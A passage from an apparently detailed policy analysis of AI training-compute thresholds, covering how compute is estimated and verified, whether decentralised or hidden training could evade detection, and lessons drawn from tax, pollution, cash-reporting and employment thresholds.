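Failed experiments generally don't count in the EU, but if the developer reuses parameters from an abandoned run, the compute behind those parameters does. The treatment of crashes is less clear. If a run stops 60% of the way through and restarts from a copy saved at 50%, the chips will perform 110% of the planned operations. A hardware-based estimate will include the extra 10% unless someone subtracts it, while the parameter-based formula gives 100%. Erben and colleagues would count only the work behind the final model, which seems right, because the lost 10% didn't contribute to the model's abilities.

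A developer can gain more by choosing between the two methods. Across 23 models for which Epoch AI had enough information, the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. Suppose the parameter-based estimate for a model is 9 × 10^24 and the hardware-based one is 1.26 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would make the developer report both and use their geometric mean:

√(9 × 10^24 × 1.26 × 10^25) ≈ 1.06 × 10^25

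This is above the threshold. The Commission accepts a single estimate with a 30% margin of error, so if a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true total should be at most 1.17 × 10^25. A developer that had also calculated 1.26 × 10^25 could hardly claim that its lower figure was within the margin, but a developer could make that claim if it never did the second calculation. Requiring both calculations would close most of this gap with little extra work, since large developers already track their chips closely.

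Unusual arithmetic could become a more important way to stay below a threshold. Erben and colleagues calculate that training with one-bit parameters might reduce the operations per parameter per token from the usual six to 0.16, which would cut a total of 3 × 10^25 operations to 8 × 10^23. Their figure is doubtful because they derived it from energy savings, and an addition that uses little energy is still an operation. Even so, regulators need to specify what to count before such methods become common.

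### Who could check a declared figure

Ansari found in April 2026 that neither the EU's law nor the revoked US executive order had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. A developer that notifies the Commission must describe its method and give its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, which is more precise than a 30% margin of error justifies.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
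|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two estimation methods | Inconsistent figures | Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the developer supplies both |
| Cloud providers' records | The most compute a customer could have used | They miss work done elsewhere |
| Test scores | A model that performs too well for its declared compute | An efficient developer looks like a dishonest one |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate under-reporting | Somebody has to come forward |
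| Independent audits | Errors in a developer's own records | A company that says it is below the threshold may have no auditor |

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of a violation. If a developer used 2 × 10^26 operations and declared 9 × 10^24, the true figure would be 22 times the declared one, and a regulator with good records should notice. If it used 2 × 10^25 and declared the same figure as before, the ratio would be only 2.2, barely more than the difference between two honest estimates. Regulators can therefore hope to catch large understatements but not small ones near the threshold.

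Cloud records would narrow the range, but Erben and colleagues say that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and consider the EU's legal power to demand such records unclear. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. This works less well for companies such as Google that train on their own machines, because the developer and the cloud provider are the same business.

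Anthropic's disclosure shows the problem with using test scores. A regulator relying on them might have suspected the company of under-reporting, and an investigation would have had to establish whether better algorithms were the explanation.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits check compliance with the law, so they help most with companies that already accept that it applies to them. A developer that has never declared a model above 10^26 wouldn't need an audit. The Commission's power is more useful here because it can ask any developer of a general-purpose model to document its training compute, including a developer that claims its model is below 10^25.

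### Whether anyone has avoided a threshold on purpose

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues describe several ways to do it but name no company that has done so. In 2025, they saw no evidence that combining models to hide compute would become common.

This is only weak evidence of good behaviour. California's main duties have applied for 11 months, the Commission could not impose fines until August, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. Proving intent would probably require internal documents, such as a plan to stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations when more training would still have improved the model at little cost. Researchers could also look for a suspicious number of models just below 10^25 or 10^26, but they would need compute totals that most developers keep secret. Anthropic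 seems unlikely to have deliberately kept models below a threshold, because it supports a threshold of 10^25.

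## Whether dispersed or hidden training can escape detection

Officials who doubt a developer's declared compute can check it against the chips the developer had, but only if they know where those chips are. The case for regulating concentrated compute therefore depends on officials being able to locate chips as much as on the link between compute and danger. Training might escape detection if a company spread a run over several of its own data centres, if many owners pooled their chips over the internet, or if someone trained a model in a secret cluster.

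People use "decentralised training" to mean both training across one company's linked sites and training on computers pooled over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes the two. Regulators should too, because a company's sites have one owner, while an internet pool may have hundreds of owners.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of text and works out a small correction to the model's parameters. The chips then combine their corrections before any of them starts the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that chips inside a data centre can combine corrections this often because the links between them carry hundreds of gigabits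 per second with delays of a few millionths of a second.

Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Sending one correction per parameter and getting the combined result back would take

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

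Training needs about 235,000 of these exchanges, so it would take more than 5,000 years.

### How sites can work with slow links

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which lets each site train alone for long stretches. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the method:

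1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which shows how far its training has moved the model.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model. The update also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.
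5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

Epoch AI reports that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet. Each site divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. The site saved most of what it had left out and added it to later updates.

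The table shows how much data each site would have to send for every 30 training steps of a model this size.

| Method | Data sent per site |
|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 32 bits per parameter | 8,640 GB |
| One exchange after 30 steps, 32 bits per parameter | 288 GB |
| One exchange after 30 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | About 2 GB |

Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing for 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet organised by the company Prime Intellect, the figure was about 82%.

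Waiting is only part of the cost, because sites that train separately also learn less from each operation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate,

extra compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

which gives a factor of 1.8 for 20 sites and 6 for 10,000. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like 10,000 sites. Google's newest version shows little or no loss at eight sites. Its models averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% for models trained in the usual way, according to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post for Google DeepMind. Both findings could be right, since a moderate waste of compute may barely change a test score.

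Wasted operations still count toward a legal threshold, so a developer trying to stay below it gets a weaker model if its training is inefficient. If dispersed training were six times less efficient, a dispersed run of 10^26 operations would produce a model no better than a centralised run of about 1.7 × 10^25.

### One company with several sites

Google used a new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing networks. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over the same distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method.

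Google has ordinary commercial reasons to want dispersed training. Under the standard method, one broken chip can halt the whole run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. In that simulation, their system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for an improved version of the standard method. Their system can also combine old and new chips in the same run.

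The published tests of model quality are small. The largest for which Douillard, Rush and colleagues report both model size and training tokens used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. That training took 3 × 10^22 operations, about a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold.

Limits on power supply may eventually push companies towards much larger dispersed training runs, since, as Transformer notes, it is hard to get five gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

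A training run split across a dozen sites would be no harder to detect or attribute than one at a single site. Each site would draw around 800 megawatts, far above the level at which satellites can detect it, and the same company would control them all. The EU and California count all the operations used to train a model, wherever they happen.

Rules about clusters are easier to evade. The revoked US executive order required reports only on clusters within a single data centre, so four linked sites could each have stayed below its limit. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this by treating chips that work on the same job as one cluster, however slow the links between them.

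### Many owners over the internet

The table lists internet runs with published sizes. The operations are 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% | Approved participants only |
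| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

Training Covenant-72B, the largest of these, took about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. If the biggest centralised runs have reached 10^27 operations, they are about 2,000 times larger than Covenant-72B's.

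Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre with nearly twice the compute, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't prove that training over the internet is as efficient as training in a data centre, though it shows that the method can produce a respectable model. In the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

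Consilience did much worse on the same test, scoring 24.2%, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a demonstration that training at this scale could work over the internet, and the company has since turned to improving quality.

Newer projects are larger. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports distributed pretraining at the scale of 100 billion parameters. If all of them are active, each trillion tokens adds 6 × 10^23 operations, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take nearly 17 trillion tokens. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Covenant-72B's developers left the network that hosted the run, and that the group's successor, Teutonic, planned a trillion-parameter model. If every parameter were active and the model trained on as many tokens as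 Covenant-72B, the run would take 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the threshold.

Consumer hardware is much further behind. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release, mentions a $6,500 run that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming GPUs. At $2 an hour for an H100, $6,500 would buy about 5 × 10^21 operations. Pluralis-8B took 40 days on 330 machines. At the same average pace per machine, a 90-day run of 10^25 operations would need about 57,000 machines.

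Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Many machines can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group does the training. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and Epoch AI reports that generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training. A developer that downloads a strong model could therefore skip pretraining, the stage that most needs fast links between machines. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster, which suggests that even a company committed to decentralised training finds central hardware convenient.

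### How fast the gap is closing

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last and thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

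Recent growth in internet training looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, whose developers reported it about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than frontier training. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but even at that pace internet training would eventually pass a fixed legal threshold. The table starts from Covenant-72B.

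| Yearly growth | Reaches 10^25 | Reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Twentyfold | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |

Finding enough chips is probably a bigger obstacle than slow links. Covenant-72B's participants processed about 200 million tokens in each round of roughly 21 minutes, which works out at

2 × 10^8 tokens × 6 × 72 billion ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

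At that speed, 10^25 operations would take nearly five years. In December 2025, Epoch AI had put the network's effective speed about 13 times higher, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the published details of the run support the lower figure.

Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge how large these projects could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. But Bitcoin miners earn money, and an AI project would need to offer comparable rewards.

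### Who answers for a public run

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run for Covenant-72B, but a government would still have had several places to start an investigation. Covenant AI organised the run and published the results under its staff's names. Participants had to upload their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a central program chose which updates to use. A blockchain, which is a shared public ledger, listed the participants' identifiers, though these could change hands and didn't reveal who owned the machines.

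The ledger belongs to Bittensor, a network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation runs all the machines that approve new entries, and only a small group can change the underlying software. A court could order them to stop supporting a run. One of Bittensor's founders has set out a plan to give up this central control by about December 2027, after which a court might have no obvious party to order.

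Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together match about 18 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s on a register, so it would have covered each participant separately.

Identifying who organises a training run doesn't guarantee that officials can stop it. Covenant AI published copies of the model from different stages of training, and anyone who has one can continue training it. If officials shut down the organiser, a group in another country could take over with different participants.

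### What Ball and his critics can show

Dean Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, argued that decentralised training would undermine compute thresholds, especially those in know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. A rule that applies above a certain amount of compute at one facility gives anyone who wants to evade it "precise instructions for how to do so", because they can divide the run into smaller pieces. Ball also warned that trying to control AI could drive its development out of sight, much as prohibition did with the drug trade.

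Ball acknowledged that dispersed training might never be practical at the frontier. In 2024 nobody knew whether a developer could combine data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Covenant-72B has since shown that the owners can differ, and Google has mixed two generations of its chips. Both results strengthen Ball's argument.

The argument that dispersed training can escape detection is much stronger against rules for cloud providers than against duties on developers. California law counts all the computing power used in a training run, even if the run is divided among several providers, but no single provider's records would show the total. Cloud companies could report smaller jobs to a regulator that adds them up, but this would put far more ordinary customers under scrutiny. Ansari also notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a customer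 splits the work among several providers.

Transformer concludes that decentralised training isn't a policy nightmare yet, and Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the frontier. They are probably right about runs of 10^26 operations or more, which still require over 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. But Epoch AI also warns that decentralised projects limit how small a model regulators can reach if enforcement depends on large data centres. A ban at 10^24 operations would set the limit at only about twice Covenant-72B's total. The published runs support Ball at that level and his critics at 10^26. Between 10^24 and 10^25, the outcome depends on whether projects like Teutonic's can attract enough chips.

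### Finding a data centre that nobody has declared

Public projects advertise for participants, but someone training in secret would avoid leaving records, so investigators would have to look for the building, the electricity, the chips or the people.

Satellites are good at detecting clusters that use more than about 10 megawatts, because cooling towers stand out on small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s, however, fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Drones capture more detail but still show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

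Data centres often use almost as much power at night as during the day, and electricity records can reveal this pattern. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and telephone exchanges also use power steadily. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites in one official count, some of them as large as 500 megawatts. A small AI training run is even less conspicuous. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an early open model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is normal for a medium-sized business.

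According to Ansari, no published study measures how often a search of power records would mistake other work for AI training. Even a low error rate could overwhelm investigators. Suppose a search covers a million businesses, flags all ten hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have to visit about 10,000 sites to identify the ten clusters.

Sales records also narrow the search. Of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI hadn't traced to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Their estimate is rough, but it gives an upper limit on how many chips a single hidden cluster could contain.

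Insiders may be the best source of information about small sites, because even a cluster that can't be recognized from outside needs technicians. If each person who knew about a site had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), a site known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one known to 20 would have an 18% chance. The true rate would depend on rewards, whistleblower protection and, above all, the country, because reporting a government's own secret project is much riskier.

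### What smuggling says about enforcement

Smuggling is the best real test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and the tenfold range is a sign of how little outsiders know.

Prosecutions give firmer numbers for individual schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case where they used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 to 6,400 chips. A single buyer who received them all could have performed more than 10^25 operations in 90 days.

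The case shows that investigators can reconstruct a scheme from shipping records and payments, but also that thousands of chips can be in transit before anyone stops them. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from convictions, because they exclude schemes that went undetected.

We can also infer little about the size of any one cluster from the total number of smuggled chips. If 200 buyers split 100,000 chips equally, each would have 500, enough for about 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Many buyers probably want the chips for ordinary business, such as running chatbots. Someone who wanted a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would have to collect them from many sellers, and with each purchase more people would know something about it.

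### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten think even some clusters above the 10-megawatt limit could escape detection if deliberately concealed. The table combines their assessment with the usual assumptions about utilisation and power.

| H100s | Power of the site | Operations in 90 days | Chance of staying hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 MW | 3.1 × 10^23 | Good, since nothing distinctive shows outside |
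| 1,000 | 1.7–2.0 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 | Fair, since the cooling looks like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 17–20 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 | Poor, unless the operator conceals the site well |
| 100,000 | 170–200 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 | Very poor, but not zero |

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's compute threshold in about a month and California's in less than ten months. About 2,500 Rubin chips could match that cluster's 16-bit performance while drawing roughly 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

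A serious training run can now fit in a small space. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 23 billion active parameters in August 2026. It planned to use 11 racks of NVIDIA GB200 chips for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). At about 130 kilowatts a rack, the computing equipment would draw around 1.4 megawatts. Marin's progress is public, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to a live record of it. But someone else could run the same equipment in a plain building without telling anyone.

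Those 11 racks would do more than five times as many operations as Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants did. A secret developer that could get the chips would therefore have little reason to recruit strangers over the internet. It could use DiLoCo to link several small sites of its own, which would make each one harder to detect. But every extra site needs a building, a power supply and people who know about it.

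For a ban at 10^24 operations, the main enforcement problem is therefore a small private cluster. Inspectors would have to find perhaps a dozen racks among tens of thousands of ordinary data centres and server rooms. At California's threshold of 10^26, satellites could easily find a site full of H100s, but one with Rubin chips and 8-bit training might draw only about 5 megawatts. A regulator that relies on satellites alone may soon miss runs above this threshold too, and would then depend on sales records and informants.

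## How other regulators have chosen between visible and dispersed targets

Tax offices, environmental agencies and nuclear inspectors have had to choose between a few targets they could see and many they couldn't. Their experience is evidence of how people behave near a legal threshold and what happens to the targets that regulators leave alone. The last column of the table marks the comparisons with AI that AI policy authors have drawn, and the other comparisons are ours.

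| Field | What regulators see best | What they largely leave out | Behaviour near the line | Response | Who compares it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax | Wages that employers report | Much self-employment and rental income | People under-report what nobody else reports | More reports from third parties | Our own |
| US water pollution | Factory and sewage pipes | Most farm runoff | Some livestock farms stay below the size limit | Pollution budgets and grants, few duties for farmers | Our own |
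| US cash reports | Deposits above $10,000 | Smaller deposits | Customers split their deposits | A separate offence, and reports of suspicious activity | AI policy authors |
| French employment law | Firms with 50 or more employees | Smaller firms | Firms cluster at 49 | A five-year delay before many duties begin | Our own |
| Nuclear material | Declared material and sites | Undeclared sites, very small holdings | Some governments hide whole sites | Wider declarations and access since 1997 | AI policy authors |

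### Income that someone else reports

American employers deduct income tax from wages and tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker. A plumber who takes cash from householders is often the only person who reports that income. IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) compares the two situations using this measure:

misreporting rate = (income understated − income overstated) ÷ income that people should have reported

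| Type of income | Who else reports it | Misreporting rate, 2014–2016 | Projected tax lost, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Employers, who also deduct the tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends | Banks and other payers | 6% | $22 billion |
| Partnership income, capital gains | Others, in part | 15% | $94 billion |
| Sole traders, farms, rents | Almost nobody | 55% | $167 billion |

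The 55% figure depends partly on a statistical model that the IRS uses to estimate the evasion its auditors miss. Adding this estimate nearly doubles the result, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. There is no newer measurement. The IRS has postponed an update due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*.

A Danish experiment supports the same pattern. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income they had to report themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the Danish government could collect most of its tax without knowing much about the other 5%.

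For AI, the closest equivalent of an employer's report is a cloud company's record of how much computing a customer used. A developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does, is more like the plumber, although a company of Google's size has audited accounts and thousands of employees who could expose a false figure. Still, the tax evidence is a good reason to collect records from cloud companies and chip sellers instead of relying on developers' declarations.

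However, when the United States began collecting third-party reports of small businesses' card sales, the businesses claimed higher expenses, and their taxable income barely changed. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) cites this finding and a similar one from Ecuador. AI developers might respond to better records of training compute by shifting work to stages that the law doesn't count.

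Requiring even simple reports on small earners can be politically difficult. In 2021 Congress told payment platforms to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods and services. The IRS kept postponing the change, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold of $20,000 and 200 transactions.

### Spanish firms just below €6 million

Most thresholds change what a company owes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied a threshold that changes only the monitoring. A special unit of Spain's tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, but tax rates are the same above and below the threshold.

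The study used accounts from 1995 to 2007, covering more than 80% of registered firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. It estimated how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the threshold, then compared this with the actual numbers. More firms than estimated reported revenue just below €6 million. Those that responded to the threshold had lowered their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

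These firms might have turned away business or lied about their revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared what firms spent on materials and wages as shares of revenue. If productive firms had stayed small, they would have needed less of both for each euro of revenue, so both shares should have jumped at the threshold. The wage share did, but the materials share fell sharply. This is consistent with firms below the threshold overstating their purchases, which reduces their tax bill, and understating wages, which reduces their payroll tax.

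A response of the same size would matter little for AI. If developers lowered their reported compute by 8.7%, only models trained with less than about 1.1 × 10^25 operations could fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU already accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train a model by much larger factors, without any misreporting.

More firms bunched below the line in industries such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale than among restaurants and shops. Manufacturers sell to other businesses, whose accounts record the purchases, so an extra auditor can check the manufacturers' reported sales against those records. By the same logic, hiring more AI inspectors will help most where chip sellers and cloud companies keep records the inspectors can use.

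Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that Spain would gain substantially from monitoring smaller firms as strictly as larger ones. Tax authorities instead tend to concentrate their audits on large firms (DiGregorio and Paradisi 2022), although small firms account for 43% of the UK's unpaid tax. This is evidence for lowering an AI threshold, but only as far as companies that keep proper accounts, and it doesn't show that a government could usefully monitor someone with 16 chips.

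### Factory pipes and farm runoff

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to discharge pollutants from a "point source", meaning a distinct channel such as a pipe or a ditch. Permit holders must generally keep within set limits, sample what they discharge and report the results. Congress later explicitly exempted rain that washes fertiliser and manure off farmland, and water that drains back from irrigated fields. The largest livestock farms do count as point sources, and the threshold for beef cattle is 1,000 animals. In a 2011 study, the economists Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found signs that some hog farms had stayed small to avoid a similar threshold.

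Permits helped a good deal. In a 2019 study of 50 million pollution readings, the economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro found that the share of American waters unsafe for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. But a federal survey in 2018 and 2019 found nearly half the length of the country's rivers and streams in poor biological condition. More than 40% had too much phosphorus or nitrogen, both common in fertiliser. The Environmental Protection Agency calls farming the leading source of damage to rivers and streams.

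When regulators clean up only the visible sources of pollution, the other sources account for a larger share of what remains. Suppose that factories release 70 tonnes of a pollutant into a river each year and farms release 30. If permits cut the factories' releases by 85%, to 10.5 tonnes, farms will account for 74% of the remaining pollution while releasing the same amount as before. If AI laws make the largest developers much safer, developers below the threshold could likewise account for most of the remaining danger.

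American regulators tried to close the gap with pollution budgets. For each polluted water body, officials calculate

total allowed = permit holders' share + runoff and natural sources + safety margin

Permits enforce the share of a water pollution budget assigned to point sources. Federal law doesn't make farmers keep to the share assigned to runoff and other dispersed sources, so states mostly rely on grants and voluntary programmes. In 2013 the congressional audit office asked state officials about a sample of older budgets. They reported that 83% had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met those for dispersed sources.

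Florida has done better with farm pollution. Since the 1990s, it has required farmers south of Lake Okeechobee to adopt measures that reduce phosphorus, and it monitors the water leaving the farming area. The state requires the area as a whole to cut phosphorus by 25%, and the average cut has been more than 50%. This works because the water leaves through a limited number of structures. AI compute is similarly concentrated, but at the point of production, since a few factories make nearly all advanced chips.

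Lawyers have also argued about how direct a discharge must be to need a permit. Maui County in Hawaii pumped treated sewage into wells, from which it seeped through groundwater into the Pacific. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a discharge needs a permit if it is the "functional equivalent" of a direct one. The majority worried that the owner of a pipe could otherwise avoid the law by moving the pipe back a few yards. A similar test for AI would cover a model distilled from a large one if it had nearly the same abilities. This test would be harder to evade than a count of operations, but developers would be less sure which models it covered.

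Dispersed AI training is harder to detect than water pollution from farms. Anyone can sample a river and find pollution, even if nobody knows which farm is responsible, but there is no equivalent place to measure all AI training. A small developer's work may leave no public sign until someone uses the model.

### Cash reports and split deposits

American banks must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Someone with $27,000 can try to avoid this by depositing $9,000 on each of three days, a practice called structuring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions structuring as a way to stay below a compute threshold, and cites a proposal to look for it by monitoring compute use below that threshold. Sastry and colleagues modelled their proposed chip registry on a related rule about cash payments to businesses. Neither work examines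 how well the cash rules have performed.

At first the law put the duty to report on banks, and some appeals courts overturned the convictions of customers who had split their transactions. In 1986 Congress made this splitting, known as structuring, a separate offence, even if the money was legally obtained. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. It held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, so prosecutors now have to show only that someone meant to avoid the report.

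The ban on structuring caught many people who had nothing else to hide. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed a sample of IRS seizures for structuring and found that the money was legal in 91% of the cases where its source could be established. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A law against splitting AI training could similarly catch a university that divides a job between two cloud companies because neither has enough free chips. Requiring proof of intent to evade the law would protect the university, but it would also make real evasion harder to punish.

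Regulators also stopped relying on a numerical threshold alone. Since 1996, banks have had to report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect are meant to evade the rules or hide a crime. The European Commission can similarly designate an AI model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it, while California relies on the threshold alone.

The threshold for reporting cash transactions has stayed at $10,000 for half a century, while prices rose more than sevenfold between 1972 and 2023. Banks now report many ordinary transactions, filing about 20 million cash reports a year. The Government Accountability Office found that investigators had looked at only about 5% of the reports filed over a decade. AI regulators are far from that problem, since current forecasts put at most a few hundred models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

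As algorithms improve, developers can train stronger models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Bank reporting thresholds don't have this problem, because a $9,000 deposit doesn't become more useful to criminals each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall as far in less than two years as the dollar's value did in those 51 years.

Bank supervision shows that raising a threshold can be risky. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny as systemically important institutions. Congress raised this threshold from $50 billion in 2018, but left supervisors some discretion over banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, fell below the new threshold but turned out to be systemically important. When it collapsed in March 2023, the government guaranteed all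 its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. The higher threshold was only part of the problem, since poor management and weak supervision also contributed to the failure.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. During the period economists have studied most closely, they had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with its own budget, share profits with staff, and draw up a formal plan before large redundancies. Many more firms reported 49 employees than 50.

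Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used this cluster to estimate what the duties cost, in a paper published by the *American Economic Review* in 2016. Their method had four steps:

1. They assumed that better managers run larger firms. Without the duties, the number of firms should then fall smoothly with size, approximately as size^(−β), which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.
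2. They treated the duties as a fixed cost plus a tax on every worker, both starting at the 50th employee. A firm that would otherwise have had slightly more than 50 does better by staying at 49, which creates a peak there and a gap just above.
3. Much larger firms don't shrink to 49, but they hire somewhat fewer people than they otherwise would. On the graph, this moves the line for larger firms downwards.
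4. They fitted the model to records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The shift in the line and the shape of the peak and gap revealed the size of the two costs.

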